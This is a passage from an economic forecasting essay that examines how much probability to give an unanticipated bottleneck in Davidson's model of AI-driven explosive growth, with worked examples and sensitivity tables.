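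The obstacles are unlikely to be independent. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that disabled all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical control cables were too close together. Similarly, slow institutions could make regulation, construction and training harder at once. If the ten obstacles always occurred together, the chance of at least one would be only 5%.

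For a case in between, suppose there is a 20% chance that the world economy is rigid, and each obstacle then has a 21% chance of stopping growth. Otherwise the economy is flexible, and each obstacle has a 1% chance. The average for each obstacle is still 5%. The chance that at least one stops growth is 91% in the rigid economy and 10% in the flexible one, which gives 26% overall, compared with 40% if the obstacles were independent. Correlation lowers the total risk but concentrates it in worlds where several obstacles occur together, so removing one of them may not help.

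Incentives to remove obstacles lower the figure further. If growth could be 30% a year but an obstacle holds it to 5%, output is 19% below its potential after one year and 47% below after three. Many people would pay a great deal to remove such an obstacle. The table shows what happens if they remove half of the obstacles in time.

| | No obstacles removed | Half of obstacles removed |
|---|---|---|
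| Independent obstacles | 40% | 22% |
| Linked obstacles | 26% | 17% |

The bottom right figure is probably too low, because people in a rigid economy would also find it harder to remove obstacles. If people removed half of the obstacles in the flexible economy and none in the rigid one, the chance of at least one remaining would be 22%.

Incentives can't change a law of physics, and some people will want to keep an obstacle in place. Benjamin Jones notes that these include the owners of equipment that would become worthless if it were removed. Davidson's answer that one willing country is enough depends on how independently governments act. If ten groups of countries each have a 50% chance of blocking growth, the chance that all ten do so is about 0.1% if they decide independently and 50% if they always make the same decision.

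### Choosing a figure

A forecaster who starts from Davidson's 25% should lower it for any named bottlenecks already in the model. The fault-tree experiments are a reason to raise it, and nobody knows which correction is larger. A central estimate of 25% is therefore still defensible, with results for 10% and 50% alongside it. At 10%, the forecaster assumes that the list of named limits is nearly complete or that people will overcome most surprises. At 50%, an unknown limit is as likely as not to stop the boom.

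The forecaster should also check whether the original 5% for each obstacle, or the 25% for all of them, already allows for people's efforts to remove bottlenecks. Davidson's 25% does, since people's incentive to remove bottlenecks was one of his reasons for keeping it low.

### What an unknown limit does to growth

Assigning a 25% chance to a bottleneck doesn't specify how the economy would grow if there were one. The forecaster can't describe the cause but can consider what forms a limit might take. The examples in the table use the definitions in Davidson's tree and assume that growth would be 30% or more without the bottleneck.

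| Form | Example | Growth outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the growth rate | Growth can't exceed 15% a year | Significant increase, if it lasts more than 20 years |
| Ceiling on output | Output per person can't exceed ten times today's level | Exponential growth, averaging about 3.2% a year to 2100 |
| Delay | A boom due in 2060 starts in 2080 | Explosive growth |
| Temporary halt | Growth stops for two years after every eight years of boom | Probably a significant increase |

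If output can rise only tenfold, the boom ends too soon to count as explosive. Output then stops rising, so average growth to 2100 would look ordinary despite the boom. A hundredfold ceiling would allow more than 17 years of growth at the boom's rate, which is long enough to count as explosive.

The effect of a delay depends on when the boom would otherwise have started. If the possible dates were spread evenly from 2030 to 2100, a 20-year delay would push 29% of booms past 2100. If they all fell between 2030 and 2050, the same delay would push none past 2100.

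In the last example, three eight-year booms with two-year halts between them raise output more than 500-fold in 28 years. No single boom lasts long enough to qualify as explosive. Whether the whole period counts as a significant increase depends on whether growth has to exceed 5% every year or only on average. A case like this is rare enough to ignore in the probabilities, but it shows why a forecast should report the level of output as well as the category.

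Only limits that prevent explosive growth belong in the bottleneck branch. If a forecaster sees a 25% chance that something unexpected will slow the economy, but a third of such surprises would only delay explosive growth, the branch's probability should be about 17%.

Davidson gave 80% of the weight to bottlenecks that take hold above 5% growth and 20% to those that take hold below it, a split he called somewhat arbitrary. Apart from China's record, his main reason for the 80% was that the rise from 5% to 30% growth is much larger than the rise from the present 2% to 5%. But he noted that the unknown bottleneck might already be slowing the leading economies.

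Davidson's 20% is a reasonable probability that the ceiling on the growth rate is below 5%. If the ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere between 2% and 30%, the chance that it is below 5% is 11%. If each doubling of the growth rate within that range is equally likely to contain the ceiling, the chance is 34%. Davidson's figure lies between the two.

The 80% is less reliable because he assigns all of it to a significant increase, which requires more than 20 years of growth above 5%. A ceiling on output could end the boom much sooner. Suppose half of all bottlenecks are ceilings like this and lead to exponential growth, while the other half follow the 80/20 split. Then only 40% of the branch ends in a significant increase. The chance of explosive growth stays the same, since the split applies only to cases where explosive growth doesn't happen.

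### Whether the category can justify any answer

With Davidson's 2021 inputs, raising the chance of an unanticipated bottleneck from zero to 100% lowers the chance of explosive growth from 37% to 1%. Because nobody can show that an unidentified bottleneck doesn't exist, a sceptic and an enthusiast can both get the forecast they want by changing this probability without new evidence.

This is a serious objection to a fixed probability with no stated basis. But two historical cases, though too few to give a frequency, are a reason to avoid probabilities close to zero or 100%. Someone who gave unknown obstacles almost no chance would have missed the effect of smaller families on growth, while someone who always considered them nearly certain would have dismissed the industrial revolution. In his exchange with Jones, Davidson imagined economists in 1600 rejecting 3% growth because an economy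 that doubled in 25 years sounded crazy.

The forecaster can also say in advance which events would change the probability given to an unidentified bottleneck. Suppose there is a 25% chance that growth has a ceiling. If it does, there is a 20% chance that the ceiling is below 5% a year, and the remaining probability is spread evenly between 5% and 30%. If growth passes 5%, the chance of a ceiling that prevents explosive growth falls only to 21%. It falls to 14% if growth passes 15%, and to 5% if growth passes 25%. Early signs of faster growth should therefore change the estimate very little.

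The forecaster would learn more from a lack of growth after virtual workers arrive. Suppose that, if growth is ever going to pass 5%, there is an 80% chance it will do so within ten years of their arrival. If it hasn't by then, the chance of explosive growth falls from 60% to 31%. The lost probability is split between bottlenecks and the possibility that AI never had a tendency to produce explosive growth, because the forecaster can't tell from slow growth which is the cause.

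When researchers identify a new bottleneck, the forecaster should move it from the unknown category into the model. The weight given to unknown bottlenecks need not fall by the same amount, because the discovery suggests that the list of known bottlenecks was less complete than it seemed.

### How much the number matters

The table shows the tree's results for different bottleneck probabilities, keeping Davidson's other 2021 inputs and assuming no collapse. The first pair of results uses his outdated 45% chance that virtual workers arrive, and the second uses 90%. The top row contains the 6% that his direct estimate implies.

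| Chance of an unanticipated bottleneck | Explosive growth, 45% arrival | Significant increase, 45% arrival | Explosive growth, 90% arrival | Significant increase, 90% arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 35% | 2% | 68% | 4% |
| 10% | 34% | 3% | 65% | 6% |
| 25% | 28% | 7% | 54% | 14% |
| 50% | 19% | 14% | 36% | 29% |

Raising the chance of a bottleneck from 10% to 50% lowers the chance of explosive growth by 14 percentage points in the 2021 version and by 29 points in the updated one. The effect doubles because the bottleneck matters in twice as many scenarios under the new arrival estimate. The chance of sub-exponential growth doesn't depend on the bottleneck figure. It is 41% with the old arrival estimate and 18% with the new one.

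In 2021, the largest source of doubt about explosive growth was whether virtual workers would arrive. With a 25% chance of a bottleneck, the tree gave a 72% chance of no explosive growth, and three quarters of that came from worlds without virtual workers. If the chance that virtual workers arrive is raised to 90%, the chance of no explosive growth falls to 46%, and only about a fifth of that comes from worlds without them. The rest is split equally between worlds where AI has no tendency to produce explosive growth and worlds where a bottleneck prevents it.

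Better forecasts of AI progress can therefore no longer do much to settle the question. Being certain that virtual workers will arrive would raise the chance of explosive growth only from 54% to 60%, while being certain that there is no bottleneck would raise it to 72%. The estimated chance that AI tends to produce explosive growth also has a large effect. Lowering that estimate from 80% to 60% would reduce the overall chance of explosive growth to 41%, and raising it to 95% would increase the overall chance to 64%.

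Davidson's lack of research on bottlenecks mattered less when virtual workers had a 45% chance of arriving. Research on bottlenecks in an economy with virtual workers is likely to improve a forecast made now more than another estimate of when those workers will arrive.
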